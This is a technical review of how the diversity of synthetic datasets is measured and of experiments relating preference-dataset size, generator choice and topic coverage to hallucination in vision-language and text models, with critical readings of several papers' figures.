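Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced DCScore in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*. An embedding model first turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program then computes the similarity $K_{ij}$ between every two texts, which is 1 if they are identical. For each text, it converts these similarities into shares that add up to 1. A text that resembles no other keeps nearly the whole share for itself, and DCScore adds up what the texts keep:

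$$\text{DCScore}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{K_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{K_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The score runs from 1, when all $n$ texts are identical, to about $n$, when they are all very different. For example, "What is the dog doing?" and "What's the dog up to?" might have a similarity of 0.9, while "How many chairs are there?" has a similarity of 0.3 to both. With $\tau=0.1$, the first two questions count as 0.73 each and the third as nearly 1, so the score is 2.46, or about two and a half different questions. The constant $\tau$ sets how strict the measure is, so scores with different values of $\tau$ are not comparable.

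The other three measures look only at wording. Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues (2024) define two of them in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*:

- **N-gram diversity** joins all the texts together and divides the number of distinct words by the total number of words. It does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and adds up the four fractions, so the maximum is 4. "The dog sleeps" followed by "the dog runs" scores 3.47. "The dog sleeps" twice scores 2.85.
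- **Compression ratio** is the size of the joined text divided by its size after compression with gzip, a standard program that replaces repeated strings with short references. A file that shrinks from 1,000 to 250 kilobytes has a ratio of 4. Higher means more repetition.
- **Exact-duplicate rate** is the share of texts that repeat an earlier one word for word. If one of five prompts is a copy of another, the rate is 20%.

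### Why the samples must be equal in size

A larger dataset gets a lower DCScore per text even if its texts are no more alike, because each text is compared with more others. If any two different texts have a similarity of 0.4 and $\tau=0.1$, the score divided by $n$ is 0.67 for 200 texts, 0.17 for 2,000 and 0.02 for 20,000. *Invent a Dataset*, by Singh and colleagues, reports this kind of per-text score for datasets of 20,000 samples. The average for GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is 0.196 in a chart that uses random draws of 2,000 samples and 0.0317 in another that apparently uses all 20,000.

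Text length causes a similar problem, because longer texts reuse more words. Shaib and colleagues compared five public instruction datasets, which contain tasks for models to carry out but no preference pairs. Dolly was the most varied by compression ratio, and Open Assistant came third. After they controlled for length, the two swapped places. The two mostly machine-written datasets, Alpaca and Unnatural Instructions, came fourth and last both times. *SPA* (2026), a paper on teaching models new facts, deals with length by cutting every text to 100 words before scoring.

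Samples of equal size make a comparison between dataset sizes fair, but they hide most of the repetition in a large dataset. If every prompt in a set of 20,000 appears twice, the duplicate rate is 50%. In a random sample of 2,000 from that set, most prompts appear without their duplicate, so the rate is only about 5%.

Equal-sized samples also hide the effect that the counting argument predicts. With a fixed generator and independent draws, 2,000 samples drawn at random from the first 20,000 are as varied, on average, as the first 2,000, so the score would stay level as the dataset grows. If the score falls on equal-sized samples, something other than the dataset's size has changed.

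### Six generators, from 200 to 20,000 samples

The most direct evidence on dataset growth comes from Singh and colleagues. They wrote eight short descriptions of datasets: questions and answers on medicine, law and Africa, two kinds of customer support, hotel reviews, Hindi news and Serbian used-car advertisements. Six generators received only the description, without examples, and produced 200, 2,000, 5,000 and 20,000 samples, each consisting of a prompt and an answer. Five generators were general-purpose models, and the sixth, Invent API, is a product of Adaption, where all the researchers work.

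The general-purpose models rarely returned enough samples at once, so the researchers repeated the request, each time asking for as many samples as would fit into 128,000 tokens of output. At 200 samples, all six generators were about equally diverse. The table shows the results between 2,000 and 20,000 samples, with every figure based on random draws of 2,000.

| Generator | DCScore | N-gram diversity (higher is better) | Compression ratio (lower is better) | Exact duplicates |
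|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −15% | 1.55 → 1.48 | 4.27 → 4.28 | 8.5% → 8.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | −8% | 1.57 → 1.69 | 4.70 → 3.96 | 6.2% → 8.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −7% | 1.60 → 1.59 | 4.33 → 4.39 | 9.6% → 12.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | roughly level | 1.53 → 1.66 | 4.59 → 4.08 | 7.5% → 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.4% | 1.07 → 1.07 | 5.50 → 5.51 | 19.2% → 18.8% |
| Invent API | +7% | 1.75 → 1.87 | 3.67 → 3.47 | 0% → 0% |

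The four measures often gave conflicting results. Only GPT-5.6 Sol got worse on all of them, and on two it got worse only very slightly. GLM-5.3's prompts became more similar in meaning but more varied in wording. Singh and colleagues write that duplicates rise with dataset size for the general-purpose models, but their figures show a clear rise for only two of the five.

The falls in DCScore are also smaller than they look. In the example where all texts have a similarity of 0.40, a rise to 0.42 lowers the score by about 15%. Exact copies barely affect the score, which would drop by only 1.4% if 200 of the 2,000 texts formed 100 identical pairs.

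The decline more likely comes from the repeated requests than from the cause Singh and colleagues give. They call it expected because each new sample has to differ from an ever larger pool, but that reasoning applies to whole datasets, not to random draws of a fixed size. If a sample takes 100 tokens, one request yields at most 1,280 samples, so a dataset of 2,000 needs two requests and one of 20,000 needs at least sixteen. Within a request, the model has its earlier samples in context and can avoid repeating them. In the larger dataset, most samples come from different requests, and nothing prevents overlap between requests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figures stay level, apparently because it repeats itself at the same high rate throughout.

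A smaller test supports this explanation. Using the medical description, the researchers compared asking for one sample per request, 100 per request, and as many as would fit. Diversity generally rose with the number of samples per request. With one sample per request, there was almost no diversity, and DCScore was 0.03 or lower for every model. However, every request in this test contained the same text, while most methods for making hallucination pairs add variety by sending a different photograph or question each time. The result applies more directly to methods such as *Synth-Align*, where GPT-4 generates the scenes itself.

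Format and content constraints also reduced diversity. When the description required, for instance, multiple-choice questions or answers in a fixed data format, DCScore fell by 15% to 22% for the five general-purpose models and stayed the same for Invent API. The requests themselves caused part of this drop, since the constrained version of the Hindi news dataset is limited to sports. The paper gives constrained averages over eight datasets, but only five of the eight descriptions have a constrained version, so it is unclear what the averages include. Exact duplicates became rarer under the constraints. At 20,000 samples, for example, Claude Opus 5's duplicate rate was 4.3% with constraints and 8.4% without them. The constrained rate still rose with dataset size for three of the five models.

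### Quality scores, and the product that wins

A judge model also scored every prompt and answer for quality from 0 to 10. GLM-5.3's average fell steadily, from 7.03 at 200 samples to 6.76 at 2,000, 6.73 at 5,000 and 6.55 at 20,000. More than half of the fall came before 2,000 samples. Invent API had the highest average of the six generators at every size, ranging from 7.90 to 8.43 without a steady trend.

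The scoring instructions mention factual accuracy, but they give the judge no source to check against, and they reserve high marks for detail, structure and depth. A half-point drop could therefore mean more errors or just plainer answers. The score does not show whether the preferred answer is true, which is what matters for hallucination data.

The judge's instructions probably also favour Adaption's product. In the paper's medical examples, the prompts from general-purpose models are short questions, such as how digoxin works. Invent API's prompt describes a 62-year-old man with a history of asbestos exposure and requests a comparison of two possible diagnoses. The instructions favour the second kind of prompt. Long prompts rarely repeat word for word, even when the question is the same, which may partly explain Invent API's zero duplicates. Length is unlikely to explain its lead in n-gram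 diversity, because longer texts usually score worse on that measure.

Some of Invent API's extra diversity may come from samples that don't match the description. The judge also rated how well each sample matched, and Invent API averaged 7.47 at 5,000 samples, against 8.86 for Claude Opus 5 and 8.66 for GLM-5.3. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness. A generator can easily get a high diversity score if its output doesn't follow all of the instructions, so diversity scores mean little without a check on relevance.

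The findings about the general-purpose models are more credible than the comparison with Invent API, since Adaption gains less from them. But they also make the product look better, and Adaption chose the eight descriptions.

### Comparing preference datasets

In *Anyprefer*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 58,000 preference pairs. The model being trained wrote most of the answers, and a judge model ranked them with help from tools such as object detectors and web search. The researchers then compared the dataset's diversity with that of existing preference datasets in two ways.

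The first measurement was a map of 2,000 examples from each dataset, made by computing embeddings of the texts and images and reducing these to two dimensions with a method called t-SNE. The new dataset covers nearly the whole area of the others and some area beyond. However, t-SNE mainly preserves which examples are neighbours, and the size of a region on the map is a poor measure of how varied its contents are. The new dataset also includes medical images and robot control, which the other four datasets mostly lack, so it was bound to reach new areas.

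The second measure was the condition number, which they computed from 500 examples of each dataset. It divides the variance in the direction where the data vary most by the variance in the direction where they vary least, so a lower number means a more even spread. Their dataset scored 1,390, and VLFeedback, a set of 80,000 image-text comparisons, scored 1,561. But the measure ignores how far apart the examples are. If the variances in two directions shrink from 4 and 1 to 0.04 and 0.01, the condition number is still 4. The estimate is also fragile with so few examples. Embeddings from the version of CLIP used for the map usually have 512 dimensions, and 500 examples cannot vary in all of them, so the smallest variance would be zero without some correction.

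Both comparisons use one sample size, so they cannot show what happens as a preference dataset grows. They also measure what the examples are about, not how the two answers in a pair differ, so they would miss a gap in the types of error covered, as would the other measures described so far. To detect such a gap, researchers would have to label the error in each pair and count the types.

### Whether a second model adds variety

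Using several generators can reduce repetition, but only if the models differ from one another. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave open-ended prompts to more than 70 language models and reported that each model repeated itself and that different models gave strikingly similar answers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined that evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* The original study treated an embedding similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline. But answers to the same prompt share a subject and a format even when they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs of such answers also exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

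They also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried, and changing the prompt reliably increased diversity. Neither study compared the models with people, but *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites work by Wenger and Kenett that found models' answers on standard creativity tests resemble one another much more than people's do.

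Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 25 measures instead of one in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. They collected answers from 18 models to 279 open-ended prompts and compared three average distances between answers. By embedding, where 0 means identical, the results were:

- 0.10 for two answers from the same model to the same prompt
- 0.18 for answers from two different models to the same prompt
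- 0.90 for answers drawn at random across all prompts and models

A second model adds variety, but a new prompt adds far more. This suggests changing a dataset's subjects before changing its generator. The models differed more in wording and layout than in meaning, so a dataset with several generators may look more varied than its content is. Between 2024 and 2026, models became more repetitive by most measures, while the differences between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. Mixing generators may therefore be somewhat more useful now than in 2024.

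Qiu and colleagues also asked people to judge how similar pairs of answers were in meaning. Embeddings of whole answers correlated only moderately with these judgments (0.42), while matching the answers sentence by sentence reached 0.61. DCScore may therefore miss differences in meaning, because it relies on embeddings of whole texts. It would score two image descriptions as almost identical if they differed only in one invented object.

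### From diversity scores to trained models

According to Havrilla and colleagues, the diversity measure that best predicts a model's performance varies by setting, so settling on one measure is practically impossible. A low diversity score therefore does not show that the trained model will be worse.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether datasets with a higher DCScore, a measure of diversity, train better classifiers. They had language models generate training data at three levels of randomness and trained text classifiers on it. When the generator worked without examples, DCScore rose from 482 to 2,082, but the classifier's accuracy rose only from 89.1% to 90.4%. When the generator saw a few examples first, DCScore rose from 1,376 to 2,048 and accuracy from 70.1% to 73.4%. More diverse data went with better classifiers within each setting, but not between them. The least diverse dataset, generated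 without examples, produced a far better classifier than any dataset generated with examples. More randomness also changes the texts in other ways, including how many have the wrong label.

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 medical samples from each of five generators, using the same training settings. A judge model then ranked the answers of the fine-tuned versions and the original model to new medical questions. For Llama-3.3-70B, the version trained on Invent API's data came first on 54% of questions, compared with 25% for the original model and 9% for the version trained on Claude Opus 5's data. For Gemma-4-31B, the Invent API version came first on 41% of questions and the original model on 21%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the original model did best, coming first on 44% of questions, compared with 38% for the Invent API version.

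Invent API's samples scored higher on both quality and diversity, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The other generators' results give little sign that diversity determined the outcome. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's prompts were by far the most repetitive on average, but the version of Gemma trained on its data came first on 12% of questions, slightly more often than the versions trained on data from Claude Opus 5 (10%), GLM-5.3 (8%) or GPT-5.6 Sol (8%).

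## Training experiments with growing datasets

Training the same model several times, on increasing numbers of pairs from one pipeline, is a more direct test than scoring a dataset's diversity. Few hallucination researchers have published such comparisons. The two most detailed both use LLaVA-1.5-7B and stop at 11,000 to 12,000 pairs.

### Generated images, from 2,000 to 12,000 pairs

The first curve comes from Wijaya and colleagues, whose pipeline combines generated images with answers ranked by a reward model. The pipeline covers ten topics, including art, school, transport, weather and daily activities. Open models from the LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL families, rather than the policy LLaVA-1.5-7B, generate the answers.

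The researchers sampled this data at five sizes and trained for two passes over each sample. POPE precision, in the last column, is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct.

| Pairs | $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ | $\mathrm{CHAIR}_I$ | POPE accuracy | POPE precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66.8% | 12.7% | 85.9% | 89.1% |
| 2,000 | 47.3% | 35.9% | 82.1% | 96.8% |
| 5,000 | 43.7% | 28.0% | 84.8% | 97.9% |
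| 7,000 | 42.4% | 26.7% | 87.5% | 97.0% |
| 9,000 | 40.7% | 24.8% | 87.6% | 97.8% |
| 12,000 | 39.0% | 23.6% | 88.1% | 97.5% |

From 2,000 pairs upwards, both CHAIR scores and POPE accuracy improve at every step, though more slowly towards the end. $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ falls by 1.2 points per thousand pairs between 2,000 and 5,000 pairs, and by about half that rate between 9,000 and 12,000. Even the smallest sample probably includes each of the ten topics many times, so the later gains must come from new scenes and questions within those topics. Wijaya and colleagues did not measure how varied the samples were.

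The comparison with the untrained model is harder to interpret. $\mathrm{CHAIR}_I$ is worse than the untrained model's 12.7% at every size, and is 23.6% at 12,000 pairs. Fewer descriptions contain an invented object than before training, but a larger share of the objects mentioned is invented. This is arithmetically possible if the descriptions became very short or if the errors were concentrated in a few of them. At 12,000 pairs, with an average of five objects per description, each faulty description would have to contain about three invented ones.

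Neither explanation fits the AMBER results well. After training on 9,000 pairs, AMBER Cover was 49.7%, down only slightly from 51.6%, and AMBER's CHAIR score was 7.5%, almost the same as the original 7.7%. More likely, the untrained model was tested under different conditions. Its $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ of 66.8% matches the one in Zhou and colleagues' earlier comparison, so Wijaya and colleagues may have copied it. If so, the trend across the five trained models would still hold, but the size of the improvement over the untrained model would be unreliable.

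On POPE, the smallest sample gives a worse result than the untrained model, and only the three largest give a better one. Since "yes" is the right answer to half of POPE's questions, accuracy and precision determine the share of present objects that the model recognises. This share is about 82% for the untrained model, about 66% after 2,000 pairs and about 78% after 12,000. The first pairs apparently made the model less likely to answer yes, and later ones undid most of that. Much of the rise in accuracy from 82.1% to 88.1% therefore comes from reversing a side effect of the training.

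Wijaya and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.6-7B, a newer version that began with a $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ of 11.7%. This worsened to 14.0% with 9,000 pairs, then improved to 10.0% with 12,000. POPE accuracy also fell and then recovered, from 86.5% to 84.9% to 86.6%. It seems unlikely that the last 3,000 pairs contained something the first 9,000 lacked. With 500 test images, a rate near 12% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so some of this movement could be noise. The data probably did little to improve a model that already made few such errors.

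### Self-corrected answers, from 600 to 10,900 pairs

Lim and colleagues report more scores at each dataset size, which shows the drawbacks of extra data. In their method, AVES-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B corrects its own faulty descriptions, so both answers in a pair are close to what the model being trained would write. Object F1 in the table combines the share of mentioned objects that are correct with the share of real objects that the model mentions, and higher is better.

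| Pairs | $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ | Object F1 | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.4% | not given | 7.1% | 50.5% |
| 600 | 38.6% | 78.1 | 5.3% | 48.3% |
| 1,300 | 28.8% | 75.6 | 4.3% | 46.3% |
| 2,600 | 22.6% | 72.9 | 3.8% | 44.4% |
| 5,200 | 12.2% | 72.7 | 3.3% | 40.8% |
| 8,100 | 10.4% | 67.0 | 2.8% | 38.7% |
| 10,900 | 10.6% | 65.3 | 2.8% | 37.8% |

Hallucination falls quickly as the dataset grows to 5,200 pairs, then levels off. On the 500 test images, the difference between 12.2% and 10.4% could be due to chance, and the difference between 10.4% and 10.6% is a single image. Meanwhile, the descriptions keep getting less complete. If F1 is calculated in the usual way, the model mentions about 70% of the real objects with 600 pairs, 58% with 5,200 and 49% with 10,900.

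The AMBER columns allow a rough estimate of the exchange rate. For every 100 annotated objects, the model trained on 5,200 pairs mentions about 41 real objects and 1.4 invented ones. With 10,900 pairs it mentions about 38 real objects and 1.1 invented ones. The same calculation for each stage gives the number of real objects the model stops mentioning for each invented object it avoids:

- about 2 from the untrained model to 600 pairs
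- about 6 from 600 to 5,200 pairs
- about 10 from 5,200 to 10,900 pairs

Past some point, adding pairs mostly makes the model leave more out of its descriptions. Lim and colleagues call 5,200 pairs a practical sweet spot and also note the loss of detail beyond it, but most of the loss in Cover had already happened by then. A developer whose users need complete descriptions might prefer the model trained on 600 or 1,300 pairs.

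A model can lower these scores by stopping earlier, even if it recognizes objects no better, because errors are concentrated towards the end of a description. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* that as a description gets longer, the model mentions fewer real objects and more invented ones. Lim and colleagues tried to prevent early stopping by having LLaVA-1.5 add missing detail to every preferred answer, but Cover still fell.

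The levelling-off is what one would expect if the later pairs resemble the earlier ones. DPO weights each pair by how far the policy still is from ranking it correctly. In the notation of the DPO loss, the weight is $\sigma(-m)$, where

$$m=\beta\,\big[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)\big]$$

At the start, $m=0$ and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Suppose training on many pairs with an invented chair raises $m$ to 2 for such pairs. The next one then has a weight of only 0.12 and changes the model about a quarter as much as it would have at the start. A pair with an unfamiliar error would still have a weight near 0.5. This could explain the plateau, but Lim and colleagues did not measure the weights, and two other things changed along the curve.

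The first is the source of the images. The set of 5,200 pairs uses photographs from COCO, a standard image collection, and the $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ test uses other COCO photographs. To go beyond 5,200 pairs, Lim and colleagues added images from a different dataset, GQA. The plateau begins just where these images are added. It might mean that more data from the pipeline had stopped helping, or only that training on GQA images helps less with COCO photographs. The change of source is less likely to explain the fall in Cover, which was well under way before the GQA images were added.

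The amount of training also grows with the dataset. Each run makes one pass over its data in batches of 16 pairs, so the model gets about 38 updates from the smallest set, which has 600 pairs, and about 680 from the largest. Some of the improvement, and some of the silence, may come from longer training. Repeating the 600 pairs for 680 updates would have tested this.

The curve also covers only the 7B model. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, Lim and colleagues report results for only one dataset size, 4,600 pairs. Training on those pairs lowered the model's score on MME, a test of general visual ability, from 1,528 to 1,364. The 7B model's score rose from 1,456 to 1,491 after training on 5,200 pairs, so a dataset size that suits one model may be too large for another.

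### Other size curves

Peng and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 pairs made by their method, SENTINEL, and found that hallucination kept falling as the dataset grew. To make the pairs, the model writes several candidates for the next sentence of a description, and two object detectors check which of the mentioned objects are in the image. Each pair has a preferred sentence with only real objects and a rejected one with an invented object. The preferred sentence is then added to the description, and the process repeats. One photograph can supply several pairs, so the number of pairs overstates the number of different scenes in the dataset.

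With the full 8,600 pairs, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 52.7% to 4.3%. Peng and colleagues report three AMBER scores but not Cover. Lim and colleagues tested the released model and found that Cover had fallen from 50.5% before training to 43.7%. The steady improvement with size may therefore be partly due to the same drift towards saying less.

Two further experiments by Peng and colleagues suggest that the kind of pair matters more than the number. In the 8,600 pairs, the preferred sentence always refers back to an object already in the description. Using preferred sentences about new objects instead gave 14,000 pairs, but training on them resulted in a hallucination rate of 4.6%, no better than with the smaller set. An even mixture of the two kinds, with 10,000 pairs, gave 4.8%, and all three results are close enough to treat as equal.

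The other experiment added 6,000 SENTINEL pairs to HA-DPO, an older dataset in which GPT-4 had corrected the descriptions. After training on HA-DPO alone, 37.0% of the model's descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 8.0% after training on the combination and 4.3% after training on SENTINEL's own 8,600 pairs. On AMBER's yes-or-no questions, the combination had an F1 score of 84.2, compared with 79.3 for SENTINEL alone. Adding a second source may have broadened what the model learned while making it less effective at avoiding invented objects in descriptions, but the combined dataset also differed from SENTINEL's in size.

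*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2025) uses the most preference pairs of the studies that compare dataset sizes. LLaVA-1.5-7B describes an image, and its description becomes the preferred answer, even if it contains errors. To make the rejected answer, the same model replaces about a fifth of the sentences without seeing the image. A template forces each new sentence to begin with an object that the description doesn't mention but that often appears alongside the objects it does. The method needs no judge or human labels, so it is easy to extend to more images.

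| Training data | $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ | $\mathrm{CHAIR}_I$ | AMBER CHAIR | MM-Vet (general ability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.0% | 13.7% | 7.8% | 30.5 |
| 23,000 pairs | 38.1% | 9.2% | 6.0% | 33.5 |
| The same 23,000 images, three rounds | 31.7% | 7.2% | 5.7% | 34.4 |
| 130,000 pairs | 23.2% | 5.1% | 3.5% | 32.2 |

The model was still improving well beyond the dataset size at which Lim and colleagues' curve flattened, so the number of pairs at which improvement levels off appears to depend on the pipeline. Cheap pairs with uncertain labels may each improve the model less, so more are needed. Lim and colleagues reached a $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ of 22.6% with 2,600 pairs, about the same as Lu and colleagues reached with 130,000, although the tests may differ in detail.

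The second row from the bottom is a partial control for the length of training. In each of three rounds, the current policy wrote new pairs for the same images and then trained on them. This helped, but less than the larger dataset did. The comparison is imperfect because the three rounds together include only about 69,000 pairs and the share of replaced sentences changed from round to round. The 130,000 pairs also added images from Visual Genome, a separate collection, whereas LLaVA-1.5 had already seen the first 23,000 images in its earlier training. New images, a new source and more training could each have contributed to the larger dataset's advantage. Lu and colleagues do not report Cover, so the table cannot show whether the descriptions became less complete.

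For text models, the closest published curve shows how hallucination detectors improve with more training data. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to mark the hallucinated parts of mathematical answers, using 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the training data. Detection improved until about half the data was used, and much more slowly after that. The training examples were not preference pairs, and a detector only labels answers that other models write. But detectors are often used to judge preference data, so the result suggests that a developer cannot keep improving the judge just by adding more examples of the same kind.

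None of these studies varied the number of preference pairs for a model released in 2025 or later. Nam and Jeong's results, from a single dataset size, suggest that the curves for such models could look different. Their method cut the average hallucination score of LLaVA-1.5-7B by 85%, from 25.2 to 3.7, but cut the scores of four newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, by only 12% to 25%. If the total gain is smaller, the curve will probably flatten earlier or be too shallow to distinguish from noise. But newer models do not always benefit less. Lu and colleagues reduced the $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ of Qwen2-VL-7B, released in 2024, from 44.4% to 23.8% with 23,000 pairs that the model generated itself.

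### Comparing published datasets by size

Papers often present a small dataset as a sign of efficiency. Lim and colleagues note that they use about 25 times less data than LLaVA-RLHF, an earlier method with 122,000 examples. Wijaya and colleagues describe CLIP-DPO's 750,000 pairs as a lot for this stage of training. Their comparison also includes RLHF-V, a dataset with human feedback, and RLAIF-V and Silkie, which have feedback from models. All the rows below are listed as versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

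| Dataset | Pairs | Source of feedback | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Cover | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | none | 7.7% | 51.6% | 86.1% |
| RLHF-V | 1,400 | people | 6.3% | 46.1% | 86.2% |
| Wijaya and colleagues | 9,000 | reward model | 7.5% | 49.7% | 87.6% |
| RLAIF-V | 16,000 | vision-language model | 3.0% | 50.4% | 81.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 17,000 | GPT-4V | 7.4% | 51.3% | 86.9% |
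| Silkie | 40,000 | GPT-4V | 5.4% | 55.8% | 83.7% |
| CLIP-DPO | 750,000 | CLIP | 3.7% | 47.8% | 85.8% |

Dataset size predicts very little in these experiments. RLAIF-V more than halves the AMBER CHAIR score, while the dataset of Zhou and colleagues, which is almost the same size, barely changes it. The ranking also depends on the score used, since RLAIF-V is the best on CHAIR and the worst on POPE. Lim and colleagues' model, trained on 5,200 pairs, reached an AMBER CHAIR of 3.3% in their own tests, slightly better than CLIP-DPO with 144 times as many pairs. But its Cover was 40.8%, seven points below CLIP-DPO's, so the smaller dataset did not achieve an equivalent result.

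Such comparisons don't show that small datasets are better either, because the newer datasets tend to be smaller but also have better judges and answers closer to the policy's own. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that training on 4,800 examples gave a hallucination rate 13% lower on AMBER and 5% lower on Object HalBench, the usual test for CHAIR, than the previous best method, which used 16,000. They credit the improvement to on-policy data, not to the smaller number of examples.

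At the other extreme, *DA-DPO* (2026) uses 180,000 pairs. The rejected answers come either from a model that sees a weakened image or from a language model that inserts errors. Two models trained on these pairs with plain DPO had AMBER Cover scores of 61.9% and 66.5%, far above those in the table, but 45.7% and 59.0% of their descriptions contained an invented object. So more data does not always make a model say less. Whether it says more or less probably depends on how the preferred and rejected answers differ, for instance in length.

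The same preference data can give very different results depending on how the model is trained. Ko and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on one set of 8,600 SENTINEL pairs in three ways. With plain DPO and no accompanying text, 27.4% of descriptions contained an invented object. When the input also included a correct partial description of the image, as in SENTINEL, the rate was 5.9%. Adding a loss term that rewards the model for using that text lowered the rate to 4.8%. The gap of more than 22 points between the highest and lowest rates is larger than the effect of increasing the dataset from 2,000 to 12,000 pairs in Wijaya and colleagues' experiment.

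Differences in testing can be even larger. Wijaya and colleagues report a $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ of 11.7% for LLaVA-1.6-7B before any preference training, while Lu and colleagues report 38.1%.

### The missing control

Testing several dataset sizes within one pipeline avoids most of these problems, because the judge, the training method and the test stay the same. Developers can use the results to see whether generating more of the same data is still worthwhile, but not why the gains shrink, since a larger dataset usually has more topics, more repetition and more training updates at the same time.

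If the smaller datasets are random samples from one finished dataset, as they appear to be for Wijaya and colleagues, each has about the same mix of early and late output. Any decline in the generator's later output then affects all the runs equally and does not show up in the curve. To detect it, a developer would have to train one model on the first 2,000 pairs generated and another on the last 2,000, then compare them.

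The most important missing control is to keep the dataset's size fixed and vary its diversity. The invented generator from the counting example, which favours 100 common topics, produces about 195 distinct topics in its first 1,000 pairs and 704 in its first 10,000. Suppose a model trained on the 10,000 pairs hallucinates less than one trained on the 1,000. The extra topics may have helped, or the extra pairs on familiar topics may have been enough. A third dataset of 10,000 different pairs, all on the original 195 topics, would separate the two explanations. If a model trained on it did as well as the one trained on 704 topics, the extra topics would have had no measurable benefit. If it did no better than the model trained on 1,000 pairs, nearly all the benefit would have come from the extra topics.

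A fair comparison would need equally accurate labels in the two large datasets, since pairs on rare topics are more likely to be faulty. Training would need to make extra passes over the small dataset so that all three models received the same number of updates. The tests would also need to include topics outside the 195, because a model trained on a narrow dataset may do well on familiar topics and fail on others. Several runs at each setting would show how much of the difference is due to chance, and Cover would show how much is due to models saying less.

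None of the vision-language experiments on dataset size includes such a comparison. For text, Gu and colleagues come closest. They compare adding topics with adding questions in experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

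## Experiments on the topics and error types the data cover

Gu and colleagues began with 8,046 training questions, three on each of 2,682 topics. A topic is usually the thing a question asks about, such as the hei-tiki, a Māori pendant. They then made the dataset smaller in two ways, either removing whole topics and keeping all three questions on the rest, or removing questions while keeping every topic. At each size, the two datasets have the same number of questions but different numbers of topics.

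The test has 177 questions on topics absent from the training data. The score is the share of sentences that ANAH-v2 marks as correct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 49.2% before training.

| Training questions | Fewer topics, three questions on each | All 2,682 topics, fewer questions on each | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 65.0% (894 topics) | 69.0% (one question each) | 4.0 |
| 5,364 | 71.6% (1,788 topics) | 73.0% (two questions each) | 1.5 |
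| 8,046 | 77.5% | 77.5% | same dataset |

The dataset with more topics did better at both smaller sizes, with about the same number of training updates. Its lead narrowed from 4.0 points to 1.5, partly because the design also reduced the difference in topic coverage. The broader dataset has three times as many topics as the narrower one at 2,682 questions, but only one and a half times as many at 5,364.

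Gu and colleagues also point out that adding topics raised the score more at each step (6.5 and 6.0 points) than adding questions did (4.0 and 4.5). This is the same result in another form, because both series end at the same score and the topic series starts lower.

New questions on existing topics still helped a great deal. Going from one to three questions per topic raised the score by 8.5 points. Tripling the number of topics along with the total number of questions raised it by 12.5 points. Part of each gain may come from training three times as long.

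Shorter answers may also explain part of the broader datasets' lead. With 5,364 training questions, the model trained on all the topics wrote 42 fewer false sentences on the test than the other model, but also 74 fewer correct ones. With 2,682 questions, it wrote 52 fewer false sentences and only 16 fewer correct ones.

ANAH-v2 chose the pairs and was also the only judge in this experiment. This should affect the scores more than the difference between two datasets of equal size. A score based on about 700 sentences has a standard error of at least 1.7 points, so the lead of 1.5 points could be due to chance. The lead of 4.0 points is better evidence, but it comes from one comparison on one model.

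### Why nearby topics might matter

Gu and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why broader topic coverage helps. They suggest that each model forms a network of topics during its original training. Topics that the model represents in similar ways lie close together, and the model tends to mix up their facts. For example, it might begin an answer about one Baroque composer correctly and then give the birthplace of another. Training on the first composer teaches the model to keep the two apart, which should also help with questions about the second. A dataset with more topics would then work better because an unseen topic is more likely to have a close neighbour in it.

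To test this, the researchers took an embedding of each topic from the last hidden layer of the model they were going to train. They grouped the training topics by their closest test topic, split each group into near and far parts, and trained one model on all the near parts and another on all the far parts. They repeated the experiment with embeddings from other models and with random splits. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

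| Embeddings used for the split | Far topics | Near topics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B's own | 68.9% | 73.4% | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B's | 69.0% | 69.2% | 0.2 |
| OpenAI's embedding model | 71.3% | 72.2% | 0.9 |
| None (random split) | 70.6% | 71.1% | 0.5 |

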